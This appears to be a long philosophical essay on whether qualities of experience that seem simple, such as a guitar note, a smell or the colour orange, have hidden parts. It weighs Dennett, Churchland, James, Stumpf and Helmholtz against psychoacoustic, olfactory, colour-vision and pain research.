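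It also wouldn't follow that content explains feel. Horgan and Tienson argue that the two are inseparable. When you see a red pen on a table, you see the red as a property of an object at a certain place in a room, and this is part of what the experience is like. But they think the feel of an experience gives it its content. If they are right, representationalists are wrong to explain feel in terms of content.

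If feel and content *can* be separated, defenders of qualia have most of what they want. Block and Peacocke think experiences have intrinsic qualities in addition to relations to the world. Papineau, in *Précis of The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience*, goes further. He thinks a conscious experience consists entirely of its intrinsic qualities and isn't essentially related to any colours or objects outside the person. He then has to explain why redness seems so plainly to be on the surface of the tomato.

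Mendelovici (2023), in *Truth and Content in Sensory Experience*, agrees with Papineau that experiences are intrinsic states but disagrees with him about whether they are essentially representational. If experiences can be both intrinsic and essentially representational, then the intrinsic concept of qualia combines two separate ideas, that qualia are intrinsic and that they are non-representational.

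Whether the qualities belong to experiences or to what is experienced also affects what it would mean for a quality to have hidden parts. If the taste of coffee is a quality of the drinker's mental state, that state could have parts she never notices. If it is a quality the coffee appears to have, an unnoticed part would have to be something her experience represents without her being aware of it. Many representationalists accept that this happens. Their example is a daydreaming driver who brakes at a red light, and so must have seen the red, but wasn't aware of seeing it.

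## The argument that simple-seeming qualities are compound

In his case against qualia, Dennett describes an experiment that anyone with a guitar can try. The player first plucks the lowest string. Many people say that the note has no parts they could describe and just sounds like a guitar. The player then plucks the string again while lightly touching it over the twelfth fret, halfway along its length, which produces a purer note an octave higher. When the player lifts the finger and plucks the string a third time, they can hear the higher note inside the lower one, about as clearly as they can hear the notes of a chord.

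### What the string is doing

The lowest string of a guitar in standard tuning sounds at about 82.4 hertz, or vibrations per second. But it vibrates in many ways at once. It swings as a whole, and at the same time in halves, thirds, quarters and so on. When it swings in *n* equal sections, its frequency is roughly *n* times as high:

*f*ₙ = *n* × 82.4 Hz

The points where two sections meet stay still. If *n* is even, one of those points is halfway along, so a finger resting there doesn't disturb the vibration. If *n* is odd, the halfway point is in the middle of a moving section, so the finger stops the vibration.

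| The string swings | Frequency | With a finger at the halfway point |
|---|---|---|
| As a whole | 82.4 Hz | Stops |
| In halves | 164.8 Hz | Continues |
| In thirds | 247.2 Hz | Stops |
| In quarters | 329.6 Hz | Continues |
| In fifths | 412.0 Hz | Stops |
| In sixths | 494.4 Hz | Continues |

The surviving frequencies are 164.8 Hz and its whole multiples. A string half as long would produce the same series, which is why the second pluck sounds like an ordinary note one octave up. Dennett reports that some people call it an entirely new sound, while others say "the bottom fell out of the note". The second description is nearly right physically, since the finger removes the open string's lowest frequency, but it also removes all the higher odd multiples of that frequency.

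On the third pluck the string again produces all the frequencies it produced on the first, so whatever has changed is in the listener. Dennett adds that she must have been responding to the higher frequencies from the start, because she uses their pattern to tell a guitar from a lute or a harpsichord.

### A limit that moves

Trained musicians and wine tasters go through the same change more slowly. They learn to describe the parts of sounds or tastes that once seemed to have none, and to tell apart ones that once seemed identical. Dennett compares this to learning new actions. Most people can't fire a single motor neuron at will, but they can learn to with equipment that shows them what the cell is doing. He thinks that everyone has a current "horizon of distinguishability", and that the qualities at that horizon are the ones that count as simple for that person.

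The general argument goes like this:

1. A quality seems simple to someone when she can't pick out any parts in it.
2. Whether she can pick out parts depends on her powers of discrimination as well as on the quality.
3. Training improves those powers, and some qualities that once seemed simple to her then seem compound.
4. So the fact that a quality seems simple to her is poor evidence that it is simple.

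When a quality seems simple, how strongly that suggests it is simple depends on who is judging. Suppose that half the sounds in a collection have parts, and that a novice notices the parts in only one in ten of those, while an expert notices them in nine out of ten. Neither ever hears parts that aren't there. If a sound seems simple to the novice, the chance that it is simple is about 53 per cent, hardly better than a guess. For the expert, the chance is about 91 per cent. So training, which shows that a novice's impression is unreliable, could also make an expert's impression worth trusting. But we could work out these percentages only because we stipulated which sounds had parts. A physicist can check this for real sounds, but nobody has a similar list of which felt qualities have parts, so nobody knows how often even the best taster misses them.

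### Recognising something without knowing how

Some philosophers argue that science could never explain felt qualities because they seem simple. Chemists explained water by reconstructing its complicated pattern of causes and effects from facts about molecules, but a simple quality would seem to have no structure to reconstruct. Paul Churchland (2011), in *Consciousness and the introspection of 'qualitative simples'*, attributes this reasoning to David Chalmers and replies that it is an argument from ignorance, since a quality could have parts that people aren't aware of. People recognise a brother's voice or the taste of thyme at once, but can't say how they do it. Their inability is a fact about them and doesn't show that the voice or the taste lacks structure.

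Churchland also argues that some qualities were bound to seem simple, whatever the mind is made of. If someone recognised every quality by first recognising simpler qualities within it, she would have to recognise those through still simpler ones, and so on without end. Nobody can do that, so everybody must recognise some qualities without recognising simpler ones first. This would be true of zombies too. They talk exactly as people do, so they would also report qualities that they couldn't break down, and some of them would wrongly conclude, by the same argument that people use, that they had non-physical qualia.

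A believer in acquaintance could answer that zombies only say these things, while people are directly aware of the qualities they describe. But then that direct awareness alone would have to show that the qualities are simple. The inability to find parts would add no support, since zombies have it too.

Churchland's other comparison is less convincing. The warmth of the air in an oven, the pitch of a sound and the red of a strawberry all once seemed simple. Scientists have since found that they consist, respectively, of the average energy of molecules, the frequency of a pressure wave and the way a surface reflects light. He expects similar discoveries about the qualities of experience. But when physicists discovered that hot air is air with fast-moving molecules, they didn't discover any parts in the *feeling* of warmth. The comparison gives us good reason to expect that whatever happens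 in the brain when someone feels warm is complicated, but it doesn't follow that the feeling has parts.

### Four things that might have parts

Someone who calls an experience compound could therefore be making any of four claims, and the guitar string example supports some of them much better than others.

| What has parts | What that means for the guitar note | Does the experiment show it? |
|---|---|---|
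| The stimulus | The string vibrates at several frequencies | Yes |
| The brain state | Different cells respond to different frequencies | Not by itself, but studies of the ear support it |
| The content | The experience presents the note as having an octave in it | On the third pluck, but perhaps not on the first |
| The felt quality | What it is like to hear the note has parts of its own | Plausibly on the third pluck, but on the first this is the point in dispute |

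A brain state and what it represents can differ in complexity. Dennett remarks that the physical difference between imagining a purple cow and imagining a green one might be a single zero or one somewhere in the brain, which would stand for the colour of the whole coat. Conversely, thousands of cells might work together to represent one featureless dot.

Responding to a pattern also doesn't require representing its parts. A lock responds to every notch on a key, since it won't open if one is wrong, but it doesn't represent the notches one by one. On the first pluck, the listener may be responding to the guitar's overtones in this way. If so, her ability to tell a guitar from a lute shows that the overtones affect her, but not that she experiences them separately.

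People who think felt quality is a matter of content will treat the last two rows as one question. For everyone else, a clear answer about content still leaves the question about felt quality open.

### Where the detail goes missing

Dennett returned to the apparent simplicity of qualia in *Why do qualia seem so simple and ineffable?* (2015), where he explained it as something like low resolution. If human eyesight were as coarse as the human sense of smell, nobody would see wings or a beak when a bird flew past. The sky would "go all birdish" for a moment, and people might think birdishness was a simple quality that words couldn't convey. The smell of violets may seem simple for the same reason.

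The essay mentions a reason why the brain might discard so much detail, which several writers had already proposed, among them the computer scientist Marvin Minsky in 1985. On this account, the simplicity comes from the way the brain gets access to its own complicated activity. *Why do qualia seem so simple and ineffable?* compares this to the desktop on a computer screen. A user drags a picture of a folder without knowing the operations it stands for, and she works better for not knowing. Different systems in the brain may also need a simplified common language, because a pattern of signals that means something in the part that handles smell won't automatically mean anything elsewhere. Dennett thinks this account is partly true but incomplete.

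Low resolution can explain why a quality seems simple whether or not it has hidden parts. If the brain loses the detail before the experience arises, the experience is like a blurred photograph of a bird, in which the camera never recorded the individual feathers. The violets give off a mixture of chemicals, but the smell, as someone experiences it, really is simple, or at least simpler than its cause. If the brain loses the detail afterwards, when the person attends to her experience and tries to describe it, the experience has parts that she can't make out, as if she were looking at a sharp photograph through a dirty window.

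Only the second story implies that experiences have hidden parts. The birdish sky fits the first story better, because the defect there is in people's eyesight. The desktop fits the second better, because it concerns the brain's access to what is already going on inside it. Dennett would probably refuse to choose between them, as he refused to choose whether a coffee taster's quale comes before or after the comparison with memory. Refusing is harder for people who think there is a fact about when experience arises.

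### The child's lemonade

Churchland says that the parts a child learns to find in the taste of ice cream were "undoubtedly there" before she could pick them out. More than a century earlier, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James used a very similar example to argue the opposite.

A child drinks lemonade and enjoys one simple flavour. When she is older, she can pick out the sourness, the sweetness, the coolness and the aroma of lemon. James calls the child's state of mind and the adult's "two altogether distinct sorts of fact". On his view, the adult has learned more about the same drink, but she hasn't discovered that her childhood experience was made up of these parts.

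He even denies that the taste of lemonade contains the tastes of lemon and sugar. The drink contains both ingredients, but its taste only resembles theirs, and one thing can resemble two others without containing parts of them. Similarly, he says that people who claim to see blue and yellow in a green are noticing that it resembles those colours.

The main objection to the argument from training is that the musician's lessons may have given her a new experience rather than revealed something in her old one. James also had an answer to Dennett's point about recognising a guitar. He says that an overtone in a friend's voice may help bring the friend's name to mind even if you couldn't tell whether the overtone was there. The overtone affects your brain, and your brain produces the name, so there is no need to suppose that you also had a separate, unnoticed sensation of the overtone.

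His main reason is that a feeling exists only in being felt, so it can't differ from how it is felt. That is close to revelation, and nobody who thinks people can overlook features of their own experience will accept it. But the objection doesn't depend on it. Training changes the brain, so it would not be surprising if a trained person experienced the same string differently. James quotes the physiologist Ewald Hering, who made the point about vision. When practice changes how something looks, we know that the retinal image is the same and the conscious state is different. We know of no pure sensation in between that stayed the same while the person's interpretation of it changed. The same is true of the first and third plucks of the string.

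### Tones that fuse

The philosopher and psychologist Carl Stumpf, a friend of James, thought that analysis does find parts that were already there. He set out his view in a two-volume work on the psychology of sound, published in 1883 and 1890. As Riccardo Martinelli explains in *Stumpf and Brentano on tonal fusion*, Stumpf considered three accounts of what happens when someone hears a chord:

- She has several sensations of tone at once, more or less fused together.
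- She has one sensation of the whole chord.
- Her mind switches between the tones so fast that she doesn't notice.

Stumpf chose fusion, by which he meant that the sensations form a whole instead of a mere sum. The more strongly they fuse, the more the whole sounds like a single tone, and the harder it is to analyse. In his experiments, listeners usually recognised two notes one step apart in the scale as two, but they often took an octave for one note. Some pairs of notes reliably produced more mistakes than others, so he inferred that carelessness and lack of practice didn't explain all the mistakes. The two lowest frequencies of the guitar string, 82.4 and 164.8 Hz, are an octave apart, so Stumpf's account would explain why most people can't hear them separately until someone shows them how.

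For Stumpf, a listener who takes an octave for a single tone misjudges what she is hearing. She has two sensations but fails to notice that there are two. This requires that someone can have a sensation without noticing it, which Stumpf accepted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Stumpf* (2009), he thought of sense perception as an act of attention through which someone notices what is there. He also insisted that people perceive a unified whole, not a collection of bits. That brings him closer to James than it first appears, since James was mainly attacking the idea that a state of mind is a bundle of separate sensations. They still disagree about whether the whole has any parts before someone picks them out.

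Stumpf's experiments don't settle that disagreement. They show that octaves are hard to analyse. James could explain this by saying that an octave usually causes one experience, and that a careful listener's brain can come to respond with a different one. Stumpf's teacher Franz Brentano also rejected fusion, telling Stumpf in an 1890 letter that a chord is a tone in the same sense that purple is a colour.

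Brentano came to think that sensations fill a sort of inner space, and that a mixed colour such as orange consists of patches of red and yellow too small to notice individually. He thought these parts lie side by side, whereas Stumpf thought that two tones could fuse. Martinelli says that Brentano's theory plainly lacked empirical support, and that no prominent member of Brentano's school developed it.

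Stumpf's further evidence was that imagined tones also fuse. A musician who reads a score in silence can tell how the notes would sound together, so fusion can't just be vibrations mixing in the air or the ear. But when she imagines an octave, she knows she is imagining two notes. This shows that the *content* of her experience has parts, though it doesn't show that someone who has never analysed an octave has two sensations when she hears one.

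Stumpf can find better support in cases where people overlook something in their experience for years. In an example from Churchland, if you stare at a word in the middle of a page of print for ten seconds and then look at the empty margin, you will see faint light and dark stripes, because the cells that were responding to the white gaps between the lines have tired. Churchland says that after-images like these are a constant part of vision, and that people start to notice them almost everywhere once they know about them. Stumpf can say that people had the stripes in their experience and didn't notice them. James would have to say either that people's visual experience contains no faint stripes until somebody mentions them, which is hard to believe, or that the stripes were conscious and people forgot them immediately.

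Still, noticing a stripe in one corner of the visual field differs from hearing an octave in a note, because the stripe has its own place, while the octave has none within the note. That makes it easy to see how the stripe could have been there while you were attending to something else. So James could be right about lemonade even if people do overlook faint stripes.

### Did the experience change?

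Dennett seems to take both sides. He says that the listener's experience has changed dramatically and lost its homogeneity, but also that the complexity she hears on the third pluck "was there all along". These claims are consistent if they are about different things, and he indicates how. The sound still gives her the same information, and she is still responding to the same complicated pattern of frequencies, but how it seems to her and how much of it she can describe have changed.

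On that reading, though, the complexity that was there all along was in the sound and in the listener's response to it, and her first experience really was homogeneous. James could accept that, and so could someone who believes in simple qualia. The believer could say that the first pluck produced a simple quale, the third produced a compound one, and training replaced one with the other. The guitar string example would then not show that a felt quality that seems simple can have hidden parts.

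The other way to make the claims consistent is to say, with Stumpf, that the felt octave was present on the first pluck and the experience changed only because the listener noticed it. Similarly, a drawing that hides a face among leaves looks very different once you have found the face, although every line was in view from the start. But Dennett can't easily adopt this reading, because it requires a felt quality that is there before the person has any thoughts about it. In discussing the taste of orange juice, he denied that there was any such quality.

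Dennett's story about the coffee tasters raises a further problem for his guitar example. Chase couldn't tell whether the coffee tasted different or his reactions to it had changed. The guitar player seems to be in the same position, since the note may sound different to her now, or it may sound the same and she has become better at describing it. If nobody can settle this for coffee, it is odd for Dennett to say that the experience of the guitar has changed. He could reply that these aren't two possibilities, because what she can recognise, distinguish and report after each pluck is all there is to how the note sounds to her. That reply is consistent, but it makes his reading of the experiment depend on his earlier arguments against qualia. Someone unconvinced by those arguments can still accept the argument from training, since its conclusion is only that seeming simple is poor evidence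 of being simple.

### Does analysis end in something simple?

Champagne thought that analysis must end in simple qualities. Churchland's point about recognition supports only the weaker claim that a person must eventually reach qualities she herself can't divide. The child with the ice cream had reached such a quality too, and she later learned to divide it.

The octave that the listener picks out on the guitar string's third pluck is itself compound, because it contains 164.8 Hz, 329.6 Hz, 494.4 Hz and so on. If she plucked the string while touching it a quarter of the way along, near the fifth fret, only every fourth frequency of the open string would survive, and she would hear a note at 329.6 Hz. She might then be able to pick out that note, which is also compound, inside the octave.

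A physicist can go further and divide the sound into pure tones, each with a single frequency. But even a physical analysis doesn't always yield a unique set of parts. Suppose two pure tones of equal loudness sound together at 198 and 202 Hz. Their sum is

sin(2π·198*t*) + sin(2π·202*t*) = 2 cos(2π·2*t*) · sin(2π·200*t*)

The left side of the equation describes two steady tones, and the right side describes one 200 Hz tone that swells and fades four times a second. Both describe the same vibration, which a listener will normally hear as a single throbbing tone. Writing the sum with two terms doesn't mean that she is really hearing two steady tones. If the parts of a sound can depend on how we analyze it, the parts of an experience of that sound might too.

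Whether an experience is simple also depends on what counts as a part. Even a pure tone has a pitch and a loudness, and you can't remove the loudness and keep the pitch. Stumpf similarly thought that people could separate colour and extension only in abstraction. If inseparable aspects like these count as parts, there may be no simple experiences, but if only separable parts count, the experience of a pure tone is a good candidate for a simple one.

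Logic also doesn't guarantee that division stops. A line, for example, can be divided into shorter and shorter lines without end. The brain gives a better reason to think that division stops for experience. If each felt part needs something in the brain to correspond to it, and the brain has a finite number of states, then an experience can't have infinitely many parts. But this gives no reason to think that the indivisible parts are the ones Locke listed, such as the coldness of ice. They might be too slight for anyone to notice.

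People have learned to analyse many qualities, but James warned against concluding that every feeling can be analysed. He thought colours, for example, resist all attempts. But he also wrote that "No one ever had a simple sensation by itself", because from birth people are conscious of many things and of the relations between them. He thought that what people call simple sensations come from attending very closely to one aspect of this experience. If he is right, a coffee taster who learns to isolate a pure sourness has found something simple, but it may not be one of the parts that made up the taste of her first mouthful.

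## What hearing, smell, colour and pain show about hidden parts

Someone who says she can hear an overtone inside a note might be imagining it, especially if a teacher has just played her that overtone on its own. The German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz described a good way to check in *On the Analysis of Musical Tones by the Ear*, a chapter of an 1863 book. If you pluck a string exactly a third of the way along, it doesn't vibrate in thirds, because that would require the point you plucked to stay still. Listeners then can't hear the overtone at three times the string's lowest frequency, but they hear it distinctly if you pluck slightly to one side. If they were only imagining the overtone, whether they heard it shouldn't depend on where you plucked the string.

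So practised listeners do hear something that is in the sound. This does not show how far practice can take them, whether other senses work the same way, or whether the parts belong to the stimulus, the brain state, the experience's content or its felt quality.

### Picking out overtones

The separate frequencies in a complex tone are called its partials. Helmholtz could pick out the partials of thin strings up to the sixteenth, above which they were too close in pitch. To teach beginners, he touched the string with a soft brush to isolate one partial, then repeated the note with a lighter and lighter touch until the whole string was sounding. Most beginners could then still hear the partial in the full note. He didn't think musicians were necessarily better at this, because although they could imagine the tone they were listening for, he thought success depended more on control of attention.

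He also said that a listener perceives a partial "analytically" if she can pick it out, and "synthetically" if it only affects how the whole note sounds. He concluded that a partial exists in the sensation even when nobody picks it out, because it makes the note brighter. William James could accept that the partial makes the note brighter but deny that it exists in the sensation. Similarly, a pinch of salt can make a melon taste sweeter without adding a salty part to the taste.

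Another of Helmholtz's experiments supports James's view better. He blew air across two bottles tuned an octave apart. At first he could hear both tones, but as his memory of the higher one faded, it seemed to merge into the lower one, which changed from sounding like the "oo" in "too" to sounding like the "oa" in "toad". The bottles kept producing the same two tones. If he had merely stopped noticing the higher tone, the lower one should have sounded as it did before. Carl Stumpf, who thought unnoticed tones remain in experience, could reply that Helmholtz still heard the higher tone but had begun to take it for a quality of the lower one.

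In 1964 the Dutch hearing researcher Reinier Plomp tested which partials of a complex tone people can hear, without relying on their descriptions. Listeners could switch between the complex tone and two pure tones, and had to say which pure tone matched a partial. Guessing would give 50 per cent correct. Out of twelve partials, listeners could pick out roughly the first five to seven. Plomp suggested that the limit depends on the "critical band", the range of frequencies that the ear largely lumps together.

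Soderquist (1970), in *Frequency analysis and the critical band*, used this idea to predict how many partials people would hear. He built tones from twelve frequencies and assumed that two neighbours would be hard to separate if their critical bands overlapped, which happens when the gap between them is smaller than the average width of the two bands. These are some of the values for one of his tones:

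| Neighbouring frequencies | Gap | Average width of their critical bands |
|---|---|---|
| 240 and 438 Hz | 198 Hz | 104 Hz |
| 920 and 1120 Hz | 200 Hz | about 170 Hz |
| 1120 and 1310 Hz | 190 Hz | 194 Hz |
| 1480 and 1650 Hz | 170 Hz | 236 Hz |

The bands begin to overlap between the fifth frequency (1120 Hz) and the sixth (1310 Hz), so listeners should hear about five. Soderquist tested four professional musicians, who had played for an average of 18 years, and four men without musical training. The musicians picked out about seven frequencies and the untrained men about five.

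That looks like a benefit of training, but the evidence is weak. With all eight men included, the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant. Soderquist then left out one man from each group who might have learned the right answers from feedback. The musicians still managed about seven and the untrained men about four. The groups now differed significantly on some of the middle frequencies, but each had only three men. Soderquist also pointed out that the musicians might have been born with better hearing.

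Whiteford, Baltzell and colleagues (2025), in *Large-scale multi-site study shows no association between musical training and early auditory...*, tested more than 260 people at six sites and found no sign that musical training sharpens the early stages of hearing. They used scalp electrodes to record brain activity that follows a sound's vibrations and comes mostly from below the cortex. An influential, much smaller study of 16 musicians and 16 non-musicians had found that musicians' brains tracked the overtones of the syllable "da" better against background chatter. The new study compared 74 musicians with 88 non-musicians and found no such difference. Its results were about five times more likely if musicians had no advantage than if they had one. Years of training made no difference either. Musicians may still be better at picking out partials, but if so, the reason probably lies in later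 processing in the brain or, as Helmholtz thought, in how they direct their attention.

### When a partial pops out

People can also hear a partial separately if it is out of tune. *Auditory scene analysis in music* (Siedenburg, Hake and colleagues, 2026) reports that listeners tolerate an error of about 4 per cent before the partial "pops out" of the note. In *Effect of fundamental frequency removal on mistuned harmonic separation thresholds* (Azar, Whittom and colleagues, 2026), 24 adults with little or no musical training turned a dial that raised the second partial until they heard two sounds. On average they had to raise it by about 15 Hz, which was 5.9 per cent when the note's lowest frequency was 125 Hz, 4.1 per cent at 200 Hz and 1.7 per cent at 440 Hz. The listeners needed less mistuning when the lowest frequency was missing from the note.

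These results are good evidence that the brain state has parts. The auditory system could hardly detect a mistuned partial unless it responded to that partial separately. It then seems to group the partials into one sound when they fit a single harmonic series. But the results don't show that an in-tune note *feels* compound, since the listeners heard one sound until the mistuning was large enough. As Azar and colleagues acknowledge, their method finds the point at which listeners start to hear the partial separately, but doesn't reveal what they experience before that point.

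People also differ in how they hear the same sound. If a note's lowest frequency is missing, some listeners consistently judge the pitch as if it were there, while others go by the overtones. *Harmonic vowels and neural dynamics* (2025) reports that these differences are remarkably stable and that musical expertise doesn't predict which way someone hears the note. So even experts hear such a sound differently, which makes it harder to rely on trained listeners to settle what it contains.

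Pitch and brightness, which textbooks list as separate aspects of a sound, may not be entirely separate in experience. Siedenburg (2025), in *Musical Psychoacoustics*, describes experiments with artificial tones whose pitch and brightness could move in opposite directions. Listeners usually heard the sound as a whole go up or down, and rarely reported two opposite movements. He suggests that pitch and brightness might belong to one compound dimension.

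### Why "ti" wants to go to "do"

If you sing a major scale and stop on the seventh note, "ti", it sounds unfinished. In another key, a note of the same pitch could be "do" and sound settled, so this feeling doesn't come from the frequency alone. In *Sweet Anticipation* (2006), the music researcher David Huron attributed it to learning. People who grew up with Western music have heard "ti" lead to "do" thousands of times, and have learned without trying how often each note occurs and what tends to come next. They expect "do" when they hear "ti", and they experience this expectation as a quality of the note.

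Huron also asked musicians to describe how each note of the scale felt, and their descriptions had a lot in common. But the sample was small, and because he didn't play them any music, they may partly have been repeating what their teachers had told them. Arthur's *When the Leading Tone Doesn't Lead* (2016) built on Huron's theory by testing how the notes feel with different chords. In later work she included people without musical training.

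Dennett cites Huron's work as evidence that qualities which seem simple are highly structured. But Huron's explanation is mostly about how a note relates to other notes, and the note that usually follows "ti" is not part of "ti". His work is therefore better evidence against the claim that the feel of a note is intrinsic than against the claim that it is simple. However, many musicians say they can feel the pull towards "do" as something distinct from the pitch, and for them the experience plausibly does have parts.

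### The limit of three or four smells

Training seems to help much less with smell. In the 1980s and 1990s, the Australian researcher David Laing and his colleagues tested how many odours people could identify in a mixture. *Detection of odorants in odour mixtures among healthy people and patients* (2025) explains that participants in this kind of study first learned the individual odours and their names, so they didn't fail just because the odours were new to them.

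They still did badly. *The Averaging Effect of Odorant Mixing as Determined by Air Dilution Sensory Tests* gives the success rates from a study by Laing and Francis as 55 per cent for a single odour, 12 per cent for two, 6 per cent for three and 3 per cent for four. If success meant identifying every odour, and people had a 55 per cent chance with each one whatever else was in the mixture, they should have succeeded with about 30 per cent of pairs (0.55²), 17 per cent of threes and 9 per cent of fours. They did much worse, so the odours probably interfered with one another.

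People can hardly ever identify more than three or four odours in a mixture of up to eight. According to *The perception of odor objects in everyday life*, this limit applies to both single chemicals and familiar smells, and trained people have it too. In 1996, Livermore and Laing found the same limit even in professional perfumers and flavourists.

Experts do have advantages. *How we learn to like* (2025) describes a study in which Bende and Nordin found that wine experts could detect lemon odour in clove odour at concentrations that other people missed. *The impact of expertise in olfaction* adds that the experts said they only occasionally came across these two odours in their work, so their skill seemed to extend beyond the smells of wine. But they identified only some household smells better than other people did, and detecting one faint ingredient is a different skill from listing eight.

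The limit counts against the view that enough training would reveal the parts of any experience. It doesn't refute Dennett's argument, which requires only that training sometimes reveals parts where none seemed to be. But we can't assume that smell works like hearing, because a perfumer with decades of experience can't name the ingredients of a mixture of eight, while a musician can learn to hear seven partials in one note.

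There are at least three possible explanations for the limit. People may experience all eight smells but be unable to attend to them or remember them separately. Some odours may stop others from being experienced. Or the mixture may produce a new smell that doesn't have the others as parts, which researchers call configural perception. For example, a chemical that smells of strawberry and one that smells of caramel can together smell of pineapple. James said the same about lemonade, and his view seems right here, because someone who smells pineapple isn't obviously smelling strawberry and caramel without noticing.

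### When everything smells the same

In 2012 Tali Weiss and colleagues reported that mixtures of about thirty equally strong but very different odours smelled much alike, even when the mixtures had no ingredients in common. They called this smell "olfactory white", after white light, which is a mixture of many wavelengths.

*Implications for human odor sensing revealed from the statistics of odorant-receptor interactions* offers a rough calculation of why there should be such a limit. Humans have about 330 types of smell receptor. If each type can only be on or off, there are 2³³⁰ possible patterns. If there are 10,000 odours to choose from, the number of different mixtures of *m* odours is roughly

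10,000ᵐ / *m*!

With *m* = 35, this is about 2³³², slightly more than the number of patterns. At that size and above, some different mixtures must therefore have the same effect on the nose. We need the experiment, not just the calculation, to show that large mixtures all smell *alike*, since they could share patterns in pairs and still produce a huge variety of smells.

Coffee contains hundreds of aromatic chemicals but doesn't smell like olfactory white, because those chemicals are far from equally strong. The experiment shows that we can badly misjudge the complexity of an experience if we infer it from the complexity of the stimulus. If two mixtures of thirty odours smell the same but share no ingredients, their common smell can't have a part for each ingredient. It may still have some parts, but they aren't the thirty odours in either mixture.

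### Flavour with a blocked nose

Flavour is a much better example of an experience with parts. When you chew a strawberry sweet, vapour travels from the back of your mouth up into your nose. If you pinch your nose shut, the sweetness and sourness remain but most of the strawberry flavour disappears, and it returns when you let go. People usually don't realise they are smelling their food, because the flavour seems to be in the mouth. Helmholtz noted that people find out how much smell contributes when they have a heavy cold.

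Here each part can occur without the other. You can taste sugar without the strawberry and smell strawberries without eating anything. You can also attend to the sweetness while enjoying the whole flavour. But the parts affect each other. In experiments by Frank and Byram in 1988, people rated whipped cream as sweeter when it had a strawberry odour, and the effect went away when they pinched their noses. So the sweetness you taste with your nose blocked may not be exactly the same as the sweetness you tasted before.

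Helmholtz gave a similar example for touch. If you slide your hand over cold, smooth metal without looking, you may think you have touched something wet. He concluded that the feeling of wetness consists entirely of coldness and smooth gliding. Most people have felt wetness all their lives without noticing this, but can easily confirm it once someone points it out. Wetness seems simple but on reflection has parts, though James would say that the person who reflects has a new experience.

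### Is there red in orange?

Orange looks both reddish and yellowish to most people, but some reds look neither yellowish nor bluish. Researchers call such unmixed colours "unique hues", and there are also unique yellows, greens and blues. This might seem to show that the experience of orange has a red part and a yellow part, while the experience of a unique hue is simple.

Dividing light into its physical components can give the wrong answer about which colours look mixed. Light of a single wavelength, around 600 nanometres, looks orange, a colour that seems to contain both red and yellow, while a mixture of red and green light can look pure yellow.

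The nineteenth-century physiologist Ewald Hering had a better explanation. As *Colour Constancy Across the Life Span* describes it, he thought the visual system has one channel for red and green and another for yellow and blue. Each channel can signal only one of its two colours at a time, which is why nothing normally looks reddish green. Orange activates both channels, while yellow looks unmixed when the red-green channel is balanced. In terms of the responses *L*, *M* and *S* of the eye's three types of cone cell, that happens when

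*w*ₗ*L* + *w*ₘ*M* + *w*ₛ*S* = 0

where the weights *w* can be positive or negative.

In the 1950s Dorothea Jameson and Leo Hurvich measured the two channels by cancelling colours. To find out how much red there is in an orange light, you add green light until the mixture looks neither reddish nor greenish. It then looks yellow, and the amount of green you added measures the redness of the original light.

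Cancelling the red in a colour doesn't show that the experience had a red part. Suppose a boat is moving north-east. A current that cancels its eastward movement will leave it travelling due north, and you can work out from the current's strength how fast the boat was moving east. Yet the boat had only one movement, which you could have divided into different directions. *Artificial psychophysics questions classical hue cancellation experiments* (2023) reports that simulated visual systems with different internal wiring produced the same cancellation curves, as long as the cancelling lights lay in the directions of the unique hues. We therefore can't work out from the curves what the inner channels are like, though unique hues may still be special.

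Other findings cast doubt on that. Scientists found cells in the eye and brain that respond in opposite ways to different colours, as Hering's theory seemed to require. But as *Sex and vision II* points out, the colours at which these opposite responses balance are not the unique hues. *Representation of Perceptual Color Space in Macaque Posterior Inferior Temporal Cortex* adds that unique hues don't stand out more than other colours, and that people and language groups differ in where they place them. It suggests people may learn to treat these colours as special. *Cone Photoreceptor Sensitivities and Unique Hue Chromatic Responses* still argues for a physiological basis, so researchers haven't settled the matter.

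There is also some evidence that the brain responds differently to unique hues. Forder, Bosten and colleagues (2017), in *A neural signature of the unique hues*, recorded brain activity while people looked at unique hues and the colours between them. One signal, about 230 milliseconds after the colour appeared, peaked significantly earlier for the unique hues. But Forder and colleagues describe this stage as "post-perceptual", so the difference might come from how people categorise or name colours rather than how the colours look.

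Even if unique hues were built into the visual system, James could still say that orange, like green, merely *resembles* other colours. You can't attend to the red in orange and ignore the yellow, the way you can attend to just the sweetness of a strawberry sweet. The evidence also doesn't show that the experience of a unique red is simple, since that red has a certain brightness and intensity too.

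### Pain without the unpleasantness

People can rate how strong a pain is and how much it bothers them, and might think of these as two parts of it. *Pain and the emotional brain* notes that the two ratings usually rise and fall together, which makes them hard to study separately. In 1997 Pierre Rainville and colleagues separated them using hypnosis. They put volunteers' hands in painfully hot water and suggested that it would feel more or less unpleasant. The volunteers' ratings of unpleasantness changed, but their ratings of intensity didn't. Brain scans showed a matching change in activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region linked to emotion, but not in the primary somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. The scans make it less likely that the volunteers were just saying what the hypnotist wanted to hear.

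In a follow-up study in 1999, Rainville and colleagues instead suggested to participants that the pain would be more or less *intense*. This time, ratings of both intensity and unpleasantness changed. So unpleasantness can vary while intensity stays the same, but it seems to depend partly on intensity. Unpleasantness might also be like the loudness of a tone, which varies but can never be absent. To show that it is a separable part, we would need a case of pain with no unpleasantness at all.

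Pain asymbolia may be such a case. According to *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain*, Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a patient in 1928 who could tell sharp from dull but seemed indifferent to pain, and doctors have reported only about thirty cases since. In 1988 Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six more patients, who recognised painful stimuli as painful but hardly reacted to them. The neurologist Norman Geschwind had suggested that damage to the insula, a region folded deep inside the brain, could cut the connection between sensing a pain and responding to it emotionally.

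On the simplest reading, which the philosopher Nikola Grahek defended, these patients have the sensation of pain without its unpleasantness. But *Pain suffering and the self* reports that Berthier's six patients also didn't react to threatening gestures, and five didn't react to verbal threats. Since threats don't cause pain, this suggests the patients had lost something broader than a part of pain, perhaps their concern for their own bodies, as the philosopher Colin Klein has argued. Patients sometimes describe feeling detached, as if the damage to their bodies didn't matter. Schilder and Stengel's patient also had a disorder that affects the understanding of speech, so claims about what she felt are risky to rely on.

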